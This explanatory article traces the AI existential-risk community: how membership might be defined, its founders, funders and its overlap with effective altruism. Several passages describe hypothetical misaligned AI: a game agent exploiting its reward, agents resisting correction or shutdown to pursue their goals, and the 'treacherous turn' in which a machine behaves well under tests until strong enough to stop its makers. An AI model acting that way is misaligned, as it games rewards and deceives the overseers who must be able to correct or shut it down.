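# Who counts as the AI x-risk community: its founders, funders and the split with AI ethics researchers

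## What is the AI x-risk community, and what makes someone part of it?

The AI x-risk community is the loose set of people and organisations who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanently strip humanity of power, and who work or campaign to reduce that danger. Its members include researchers, donors, campaigners and employees of AI companies. It took shape in the early 2000s around a few small institutes and internet forums, and for most of its history few outsiders had heard of it. It has no membership list, and outsiders often include people who say they don't belong to it.

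### The terms and the argument

"X-risk" is short for *existential risk*, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The term covers permanent rule by machines, even if nobody died, but not a plague that killed a tenth of the world's population if civilisation recovered.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual or economic work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. OpenAI's concerns economically valuable work, while Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, require an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some members of the community expect it to follow AGI quickly, because AGI could take over the work of improving AI.

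*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers do not write goals into a modern system, but train it by rewarding some outputs over others. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. It learned to circle a lagoon, where it kept hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

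*AI safety* has two meanings that are often confused. The broad one covers any work that makes AI less harmful, and the narrow one refers to the research field that grew largely out of the x-risk community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the narrow tradition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their worries into five technical problems, including unwanted side effects and systems that exploit flaws in their reward functions. *AI ethics* is the study of the harms of deployed AI, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) divides researchers into an "AI-Ethics community" and an "AI-Safety community" by whether they prioritise immediate harms or existential threats, but describes the labels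 as a convenience and the concerns as overlapping.

The *rationalist* movement, which is distinct from the philosophical school of rationalism, formed around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason more accurately, preferably with numbers. *Effective altruism*, or EA, uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and careers do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give away at least 10% of one's income. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists regard extinction as an especially bad outcome because future people could vastly outnumber the living.

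These movements overlap with the x-risk community but are not the same as it. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in an interview that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has received much more of the movement's money for years, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). People can also fear a catastrophe in their own lifetime without accepting longtermism.

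The core argument is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AGI, and will probably go on to build systems more capable than any person. The more capable these systems become, the more useful it is to run them as agents, which take long sequences of actions towards a distant goal without supervision. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such an agent has the goal its makers intended; like the boat program, it may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward. An agent with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and without being switched off. (Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*.) If the agent is also better than people at the skills they use to keep control, they may lose that control permanently. Humanity might then be "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'",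 in the words of the safety researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). Many members also worry that people will use AI to build biological weapons or wage cyberwar.

### Four tests of membership

One obvious test of membership is whether someone assigns a substantial probability to an AI catastrophe, but it is unclear how high that probability must be. The argument for catastrophe includes four steps: companies build superhuman systems, they run them as agents, the agents have the wrong goals, and people fail to stop them. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it, arrives at about 41%, while someone who gives each step 50% arrives at about 6%. Both might reasonably think AI is the most dangerous technology in the world, but a 10% cut-off would include only the first.

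Setting a low bar for belief in AI x-risk would make most Americans part of the community. Forlini cites a 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and most of them have presumably never read LessWrong. AI companies now express similar concern. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development on the same Saturday in September 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day in December. A company can have commercial reasons to ask for rules, so such statements are weak evidence of what its leaders believe. A test based on belief would also wrongly exclude an engineer who puts the risk at only 2% but devotes a career to it because even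 a 2% chance of everyone dying means a large number of expected deaths.

Belief in AI x-risk is also hard to separate from contact with the community and its ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63% of the AI experts it surveyed did not know the idea of instrumental convergence, and that those more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. The paper suggests that sceptics may simply not have read the literature, but it is just as possible that worried people are more likely to read it.

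Another way to define the community is by occupation, counting the people who work to reduce the risk. A major advantage is that job titles and payrolls can be checked. This definition includes alignment researchers, policy staff and full-time campaigners, even those who think the danger is modest. It leaves out donors, who typically earn their money elsewhere, and students who have not yet found a job in the field.

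It also includes people whose only connection to the community is a grant. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar who studies the community, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about computer science professors who accepted money from the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried's fund to skip a semester's teaching. She said they regarded it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". Organisations are also hard to classify. When a writer on the EA Forum listed the grantmaker Longview as part of the "AI x-risk community", the commenter Violet Hour objected that AI was only one of Longview's six focus areas.

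Members also disagree about what counts as reducing the risk. Campos and Schiff describe a split over OpenAI and Anthropic. Some members think these companies take the danger more seriously than their rivals do, while others hold them mainly responsible for speeding it up. To those who hold the second view, a safety researcher at Anthropic is in the wrong occupation.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Members can therefore be identified by their **network**, meaning the forums, funders and training programmes they share. One such programme is SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. This test includes the donors and students whom the occupation test misses, and it shows how ideas and jobs move through the community.

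But people can have social ties to the community without sharing its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Émile Torres, now one of its fiercest critics, spent ten years in the community and worked on AI safety. A test based on network ties would still count Torres if it ignored when those ties existed. Such a test can also make people suspect because of whom they married. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo circulated in the White House in September 2026 listed Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among the builders of the EA network and highlighted her husband's career in AI safety philanthropy.

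There may be more than one network. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum writer aog distinguishes two clusters. One, around LessWrong and the campaign group PauseAI, wants to pause or stop AI development. The other, around Anthropic and the research groups Redwood and METR, works on practical safety techniques. Shared funding is also a poorer guide to membership than it used to be. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy in the field around 2023, so a government-funded safety researcher may share no donors with anyone on LessWrong.

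One way to decide who belongs is to ask people whether they identify as members, which avoids pinning beliefs on them that they don't hold. But the community has no agreed name. "AI safety" is too broad, "EA" is a different thing, and "doomer" is usually an insult. Even within EA, some people reject the idea of membership as an identity. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, called EA "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement" in interviews that eNCA published. Using the labels also carries risks. Bankman-Fried, once the face of EA, went to prison for fraud, and President Trump's officials spent September 2026 attacking the movement by name. People with something to lose therefore have good reason to drop the label while keeping the views. Conversely, a company can call itself safety-minded because it sounds good.

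### How scholars draw the line

Ahmed and four co-authors made the best-known attempt to describe the community in "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They describe it as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and study it at four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Activity at one site leads to activity at the others. For example, a student might find the ideas on a forum, learn from a forecast that time may be short, enter a competition for the best work on the problem, and post the resulting paper on the same forum. Members call this "field-building", as UC Santa Cruz (2025) noted in announcing a talk by Ahmed.

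This test is mainly about networks, which shared beliefs hold together. Its strength is that it explains how ideas can persist while individuals come and go. It fits people who came up through the forums much better than established scientists who changed their minds late. Ahmed and colleagues began the work in 2022, when large sums were coming in from Bankman-Fried, and a study started today might give prizes less prominence. Later writers have also described the community differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, cites Ahmed and colleagues for a community of alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance researchers with overlapping funders. That list of research specialisms has no obvious place for a donor or a career adviser.

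Campos and Schiff approach the question through funding, defining an "AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector" whose members "seek to mitigate extreme AI-related risks through and with private philanthropy". This suits their purpose because one can look up grants. It is less helpful for classifying a volunteer who has never had a grant or a civil servant at a government safety institute. "Extreme" is also broader than "existential" because it includes catastrophes that humanity would survive. Campos and Schiff concede that any broad description of the safety and ethics communities will mischaracterise many of their members, and they note that the two communities share concerns, including privacy, manipulation and job losses.

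The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "AI safety" should mean research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI's development and deployment, a view they call the Safety Conception. They contrast it with two narrower views. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. They argue that many researchers profess the Safety Conception but behave as if the Catastrophic Conception were true.

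Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for preferring the wide definition. The first is that it helps explain technical safety work, most of which consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that don't depend on the size of the harm. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both were in its training data. The second is that funders and governments would probably prevent more harm if they chose projects and advisers purely by how much harm each could prevent, rather than ruling out ordinary harms in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry that extinction would then become a lower priority by arguing that work on catastrophe would still come first wherever it had the stronger case.

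That reply is fair, but it shifts the disagreement to priorities. Even with a shared definition, people who think extinction is likely and people who think it is science fiction will rank the same projects in opposite orders. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, is more relaxed about the ambiguity and calls AI safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety matter, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, concentrated on mass casualties and severe financial damage, so a model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

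Working in "AI safety" is weak evidence that someone belongs to the AI x-risk community. As the term is used more broadly, it becomes a poorer guide to a person's views on extinction.

### Six cases

A rough scoring of six public figures looks like this:

| | Belief | Occupation | Network | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timnit Gebru | No | No | No | No |
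| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Partly | Weakly | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Disputed | Yes | With AI safety, yes; with EA, no |
| Sam Altman | Yes, in public | Disputed | Partly | No |
| Bernie Sanders | Yes, among other dangers | Partly | Weakly | No |

Yudkowsky clearly belongs to the AI x-risk community. He founded one of the first organisations to work on extinction from AI, wrote the essays that became the rationalists' core texts, and wants to halt advanced AI development until a technical solution is in sight.

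Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google pushed out in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, fails all four tests. Yet she works full time on the harms of AI, and in 2022 her institute set out to launch a "Slow AI" movement. When a group from the x-risk side called for a pause the next year, she criticised its emphasis on extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite her 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini, on bias in commercial gender classification, as AI safety work under their definition. So she can be an AI safety researcher in the wide sense while being well outside the x-risk community.

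A test based on social ties would miss Geoffrey Hinton. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and left Google in 2023 citing his growing fear of AI. He came to that fear from mainstream academic machine learning. A definition that excluded him for lacking a LessWrong account would be clearly too narrow, since few people have done more to warn the public.

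Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is harder to classify. There is little doubt that he takes the risk seriously. He has put the chance that AI goes very, very badly at 25%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in the technology publication The Information. In September 2026 he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and once led OpenAI's safety team. He is also the brother-in-law of Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA figure who works at Anthropic.

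Curi and Caputo note that he insists he is not a member of the EA movement. The AFP article that eNCA ran is inconsistent about how far this denial goes. The text says he "now distances himself", but the photo caption says he denies "any link", a much stronger claim that is hard to reconcile with his family's and staff's ties to the movement. Either way, he has not disowned the fear of catastrophe that the x-risk community shares. People have long disagreed about whether his work at Anthropic reduces the danger by building the safest version of a technology that was coming anyway, or helps that technology arrive sooner.

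Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Some of OpenAI's early safety staff came from the x-risk network. But signing a statement takes little effort, and Altman's main occupation is building AI systems. He passes the belief test only if one takes his public statements at face value. He also speaks as the head of a company and does not claim to belong to any such community.

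Sanders, the democratic socialist senator from Vermont, has warned that people could lose control of AI and has sponsored a bill on it, but he gives at least as much attention to lost jobs and the power of billionaires. If membership is judged by belief, he belongs somewhere near Yudkowsky, but someone who mapped the community from its grants, forums and training programmes would probably never find him.

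## Who founded it?

The AI x-risk community grew out of a few email lists of the 1990s, whose members mostly looked forward to superhuman AI. Two of those members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, have the best claim to be the community's founders, though neither set out to warn people about AI. Yudkowsky, who quit school as a teenager and taught himself, wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded an institute at Oxford that at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement.

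### Forerunners

The worry is older than the community. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine might act too fast for its operators to intervene, so they should be sure they had given it the purpose they wanted. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that "we still have not solved it".

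In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to outdo people in this way would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

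Wiener and Good had together made most of the later argument, but neither started an organisation to act on it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge added a timescale in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards.

### The mailing lists

Vinge's readers met on the Extropy Institute's email list, Extropians. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the institute in 1992, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Its members were *transhumanists*, people who hope to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and eventually to become more than human. More's principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and the early movement had a libertarian streak.

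Bostrom remembers the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, as regulars. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of building things atom by atom with nanotechnology, was also a member. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes Julian Assange and several pioneers of cryptocurrency among the members. Maxwell Tabarrok went through the archive for *A double feature on the extropians* (2023) and repeatedly found today's arguments about AI and existential risk. Three of the participants, Sandberg, More and Yudkowsky, met online to debate the future of AI again shortly before Mindplex published *An extropian festival* (2026).

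Yudkowsky thought the list's members talked too much and did too little. In April 1999 he announced a spin-off for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, meaning the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, "as fast as possible" (Yudkowsky, 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*). He barred philosophy, ethics and morality as topics, with narrow exceptions. He said the movement had plenty of brains but little money, so he would relax the required dedication enough to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested. In February 2000 he started another list, SL4, named after "shock level 4", the top of his scale of how startling an idea about the future is.

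In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism academically respectable and free it from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in it. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members.

### An institute to build superintelligence

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had written a plan for reaching the Singularity by 2010. He was in a hurry because he feared extinction. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and argued that a superintelligence had to arrive first to prevent this. So he was worried about existential risk from the beginning, but he saw AI as the way to prevent it. The plan called for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians". If laws got in the way, the project could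 move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who were its patrons. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. When the artist Natasha Vita-More asked on the Extropians list whether the institute meant to do research or "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." The exchange appears in an email by Brian Atkins (2000), *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*. Atkins, who signed as the institute's director, added only that someone else was handling the conferences and publicity.

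### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind about AI risk in a series of essays in September 2008. He recalled that in the late 1990s he had seen no need to make a superintelligence safe, because he believed that any superintelligence would understand morality better than people do and would therefore do what was right. He had what he considered a formal argument for this. If life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act accordingly. If life has no meaning, nothing is right or wrong, so that case can be ignored.

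*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes Yudkowsky's first doubt. He had left morality for the superintelligence to figure out, but in 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to die even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would probably feel that way. Yudkowsky felt that he owed Atkins an AI that would respect this wish, so he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine. He thought of this as a small repair, but it made him consider for the first time what the program would have to contain.

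For about two years Yudkowsky kept the old plan but added a safety feature he called "Friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably benevolent goals. He published a long document on how to create it in June 2001. His notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* announced that the institute had also begun urging the idea on other AI projects. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he admits that Friendly AI was a contingency plan at this stage, and that he still meant to start programming as soon as the money came in.

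Yudkowsky says he finally gave up the plan because of a science fiction story he never finished, in which a mindless physical effect forced events towards a particular outcome. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he explains that he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw all three as examples of what he called an "optimization process". Such a process steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and nothing guarantees that the range is a good one. An AI of this kind uses a model to predict the results of its actions and a function to score them, then does whatever scores highest. If you change the function, the same intelligence will pursue something else. Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

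In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his full realisation to late 2002. He blamed himself for being willing to gamble. He had known he might be making a fundamental mistake but had constructed clever reasons to go ahead anyway, never quite believing that the mistake could kill everyone. He decided to write no code until he knew how to make the result safe.

This is a memoir, and Yudkowsky admits in it that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. The emails of 1999 and 2000 confirm where he started, but the date of the turning point is less clear. MIRI's 2024 strategy update says the institute shifted its focus to alignment around 2003, which fits his account, while Campos and Schiff put the change in 2005. The document of June 2001 shows that he was already working on alignment well before either date, even if he had not yet given up on building AI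 himself.

The argument that converted Yudkowsky also has a gap. Under the original essay, a commenter called Roko wrote that not all minds are optimisation processes, and that there was no evidence that a mind that keeps rewriting itself will become one. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think humans were tidy maximisers either, but "the insight is the insight". The insight refutes his earlier belief that intelligence brings goodness, but it doesn't establish what goals a real AI system would have, which depends on how people build it.

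MIRI now campaigns to stop the kind of development that its founders set out to accelerate.

### Bostrom's definition and the Oxford institute

Bostrom gave the community its central term in a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", which appeared in the World Transhumanist Association's journal. His definition was essentially the one still in use, and he sorted the disasters it covered into four types:

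- A *bang* is a sudden disaster that causes extinction.
- In a *crunch*, people survive but can never develop into posthumans.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a tiny fraction of what would have been desirable. One example is a single uploaded mind taking over the world.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things that made it worth having.

The descriptions of three of the four types mention posthumanity, so the definition reflects its origins. Many people still use it with a more modest idea of humanity's potential.

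Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were, and a badly programmed superintelligence came only fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but this was his subjective opinion, with no calculation behind it. In another paper, from 2003, he introduced the example that made the AI scenario famous, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then ever larger portions of space, into paperclip factories.

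By then Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) describes how Bostrom met James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist. According to institute lore, Bostrom won him over at a university dinner, but Bostrom can't remember which dinner was which and says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which at first had only enough money for a few people for three years. Campos and Schiff date the institute to 2003, which is too early. Oxford closed it in April 2024, after 19 years.

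Sandberg, from the Extropians list, was one of the first people Bostrom hired. The institute's early work was mainly on human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on improving cognition, but it also studied global catastrophes. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited a book on these catastrophes that included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. The chapter mattered a good deal for Yudkowsky, who had no degree and had published almost nothing in academic venues. The institute wound down most of its enhancement work and put AI near the centre only in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved.

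### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had meanwhile decided that it needed more people. It describes its main focus from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities around existential risk and better reasoning. It co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, but a blog did more to build those communities.

Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and FHI sponsored it. He and Yudkowsky were the main writers. Yudkowsky wrote long posts on probability, cognitive bias, quantum physics, morality and AI, which his fans came to call "the Sequences". Readers who came for the psychology of bad decisions would eventually reach an essay about superintelligence. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post. That December the institute used it to recruit visiting fellows. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on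 a rolling basis* (Anna, 2009) offered them room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other pay.

The blog's two founders, Hanson and Yudkowsky, never agreed about AI. In late 2008 they argued for weeks over how suddenly it would advance, in a debate that MIRI later published as a book. Yudkowsky thought that a single system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world before anyone could react. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations that spread through the economy, so no single project was likely to get so far ahead. If Hanson is right, people will have many chances to notice and correct mistakes. Much of the case for treating AI as a uniquely urgent danger depends on how suddenly it advances.

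### How effective altruism took up AI

Effective altruism began with global health. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, looked for the charities that did the most good per pound and settled on ones that treated neglected diseases in poor countries. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, a graduate student, and together they started a pledge called Giving What We Can, which was unrelated to AI.

But Ord worked for Bostrom, and the Centre for Effective Altruism later shared FHI's offices. There was also an argument that appealed to people who liked to compare charities with numbers. In a 2013 paper Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth

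10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

lives in expectation, or a hundred million. No malaria charity could compete with that.

The arithmetic is fine, but the inputs are open to challenge. It counts people who will never exist as losses comparable to deaths, which many philosophers reject. It also requires a donor to know that a grant reduces the risk by one part in a hundred million, when nobody can measure anything so small. Phil Goetz made a related complaint in 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, comparing the case for Friendly AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Carl Shulman replied that the probabilities still mattered. If AI were unlikely enough to cause extinction, the same reasoning would favor spending the money on asteroids, where there was a clear way to use it to reduce risk.

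So even someone who accepted the value of the future had to be persuaded that AI was dangerous and that somebody could usefully work on it. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky was not persuaded. He had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists relied on, and he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong itself. He had three main objections to its ideas:

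1. The institute hoped to build an AI with a provably friendly goal. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would be extremely dangerous however careful the proof was, since one hidden error could be fatal.
2. The institute had neglected the difference between an *agent*, which acts on the world, and a *tool*, which works out an answer and shows it to a person. Google Maps finds the best route but doesn't drive the car. He expected developers to build tools first, and those tools could help to make later systems safe.
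3. The predicted catastrophe needed many separate assumptions to be true together, so it was less likely than the institute made it sound.

He also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements and little to show for its work. It seemed to think its staff were unusually rational, and he saw no good reason to believe that. He concluded that giving it money might well do harm.

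Yudkowsky's reply concentrated on tools. He argued that a program that can plan a cure for cancer has to search an enormous number of possible plans and choose which to display, and that a person who can't fully understand a plan can't check it either. Later developments have supported him more than Karnofsky on this point. The chatbots of 2022 looked much like tools, but companies soon turned them into agents because customers wanted the work done for them. The organisational criticism was harder to dismiss. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, with making it more professional and improving its relations with effective altruists.

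The critique probably helped bring AI into effective altruism, because Karnofsky, one of the movement's most respected sceptics, had thought the subject worth thousands of words. By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of the risk.

### Peter Thiel and DeepMind

From the start, the x-risk community knew the people who wanted to build AGI, and often they were the same people. By October 2000 Yudkowsky was trading comments on Friendly AI with Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind was trying to build a thinking machine. Goertzel expected an AI to become smarter slowly, within a human economy. In a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky wrote that he hoped to convince Goertzel that it might happen very fast, or at least that Goertzel should design for that case.

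Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was another builder who read Yudkowsky closely. When Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why he had stopped trying to write an AI, Legg objected in the comments. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer to find than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a group that insisted on safety first would lose the race and have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added later: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that building AGI sooner was pointless unless you knew the result would be good.

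Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, with the stated mission of developing AGI. Campos and Schiff, citing a book by the journalist Cade Metz, report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who was then the Singularity Institute's lead donor. Thiel, the kind of supporter Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had called for, became DeepMind's first investor.

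In a 2011 interview published on LessWrong, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered virus. He thought someone would build AGI anyway, so people who understood the danger should be among the first to do so. Yudkowsky had already publicly rejected that argument when he made the introduction, but his institute's network still helped to finance one of the most capable AGI companies in the world.

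### Cambridge and Superintelligence

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writings and also invested in DeepMind. His later donations made him one of the field's main funders. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, and told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price soon took up a chair at Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had estimated in a book that civilisation had even odds of surviving the century. In 2012 the three announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Rees had come to his worries through nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so the centre brought in scientific prestige from outside the transhumanist mailing lists.

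By then Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general. Ough reports that the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and came out on its own in 2014 as *Superintelligence* (Campos and Schiff give 2013). The book collected ideas that members of the two institutes had been discussing for over a decade and put them into the language of academic philosophy. It separated intelligence from goals, much as Yudkowsky had in 2002, and argued for instrumental convergence.

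It also popularised a problem with relying on tests to decide whether an AI is safe to release. If a machine has goals its makers would dislike, and they can still shut it down, it has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop them. A harmless machine would pass the same tests, so passing them does not prove that a machine is harmless. Bostrom called the moment when the machine stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

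These arguments were all made from first principles and concerned machines that did not exist. Campos and Schiff note a criticism that only a minority of people at the two institutes had backgrounds in technical AI research, so the institutes' concepts might fit real systems badly. Bostrom's book still found admirers in Silicon Valley. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public, and Sam Altman, then 29 and newly in charge of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In 2015, Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI.

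## How did it enter AI companies, universities and governments?

In 2014 nearly everyone working full time on the risk of extinction from AI was at one of a few small institutes. By the end of 2023 the heads of the three leading AI companies had signed a statement on that risk, and the British government had hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. Members of the community did some of this by persuasion, but they also took jobs at the organisations they wanted to influence, and several later left to start their own.

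### Puerto Rico

Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later became a safety researcher at DeepMind. The following January, FLI brought AI researchers and x-risk people together for a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The organisers barred journalists, and nobody could repeat another person's remarks without permission.

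Most sessions dealt with jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive, so a professor could attend without seeming to endorse Yudkowsky. The most speculative session, on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", had talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and others, and a panel that included Legg, Yudkowsky and Vinge.

FLI then published an open letter in favour of research on making AI robust and beneficial. Russell, Norvig, Stephen Hawking and Yudkowsky were among the first 70 or so to sign, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. The letter eventually had 11,251 signatories. It put Yudkowsky's name beside those of the field's leaders, though signing committed people to very little. Few people would oppose the letter's aim, and the research agenda that came with it began with short-term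 questions such as AI's effect on the economy.

Many AI researchers still didn't want to discuss the subject. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for FLI, recalled watching all four of the White House's AI symposia that summer and often hearing researchers insist on discussing only short-term issues.

### The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought Legg's company, DeepMind, the year before. Legg had given a similar reason for building AGI, and Altman was now using it to argue for competing with DeepMind. A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the new lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who later became the x-risk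 community's largest donor.

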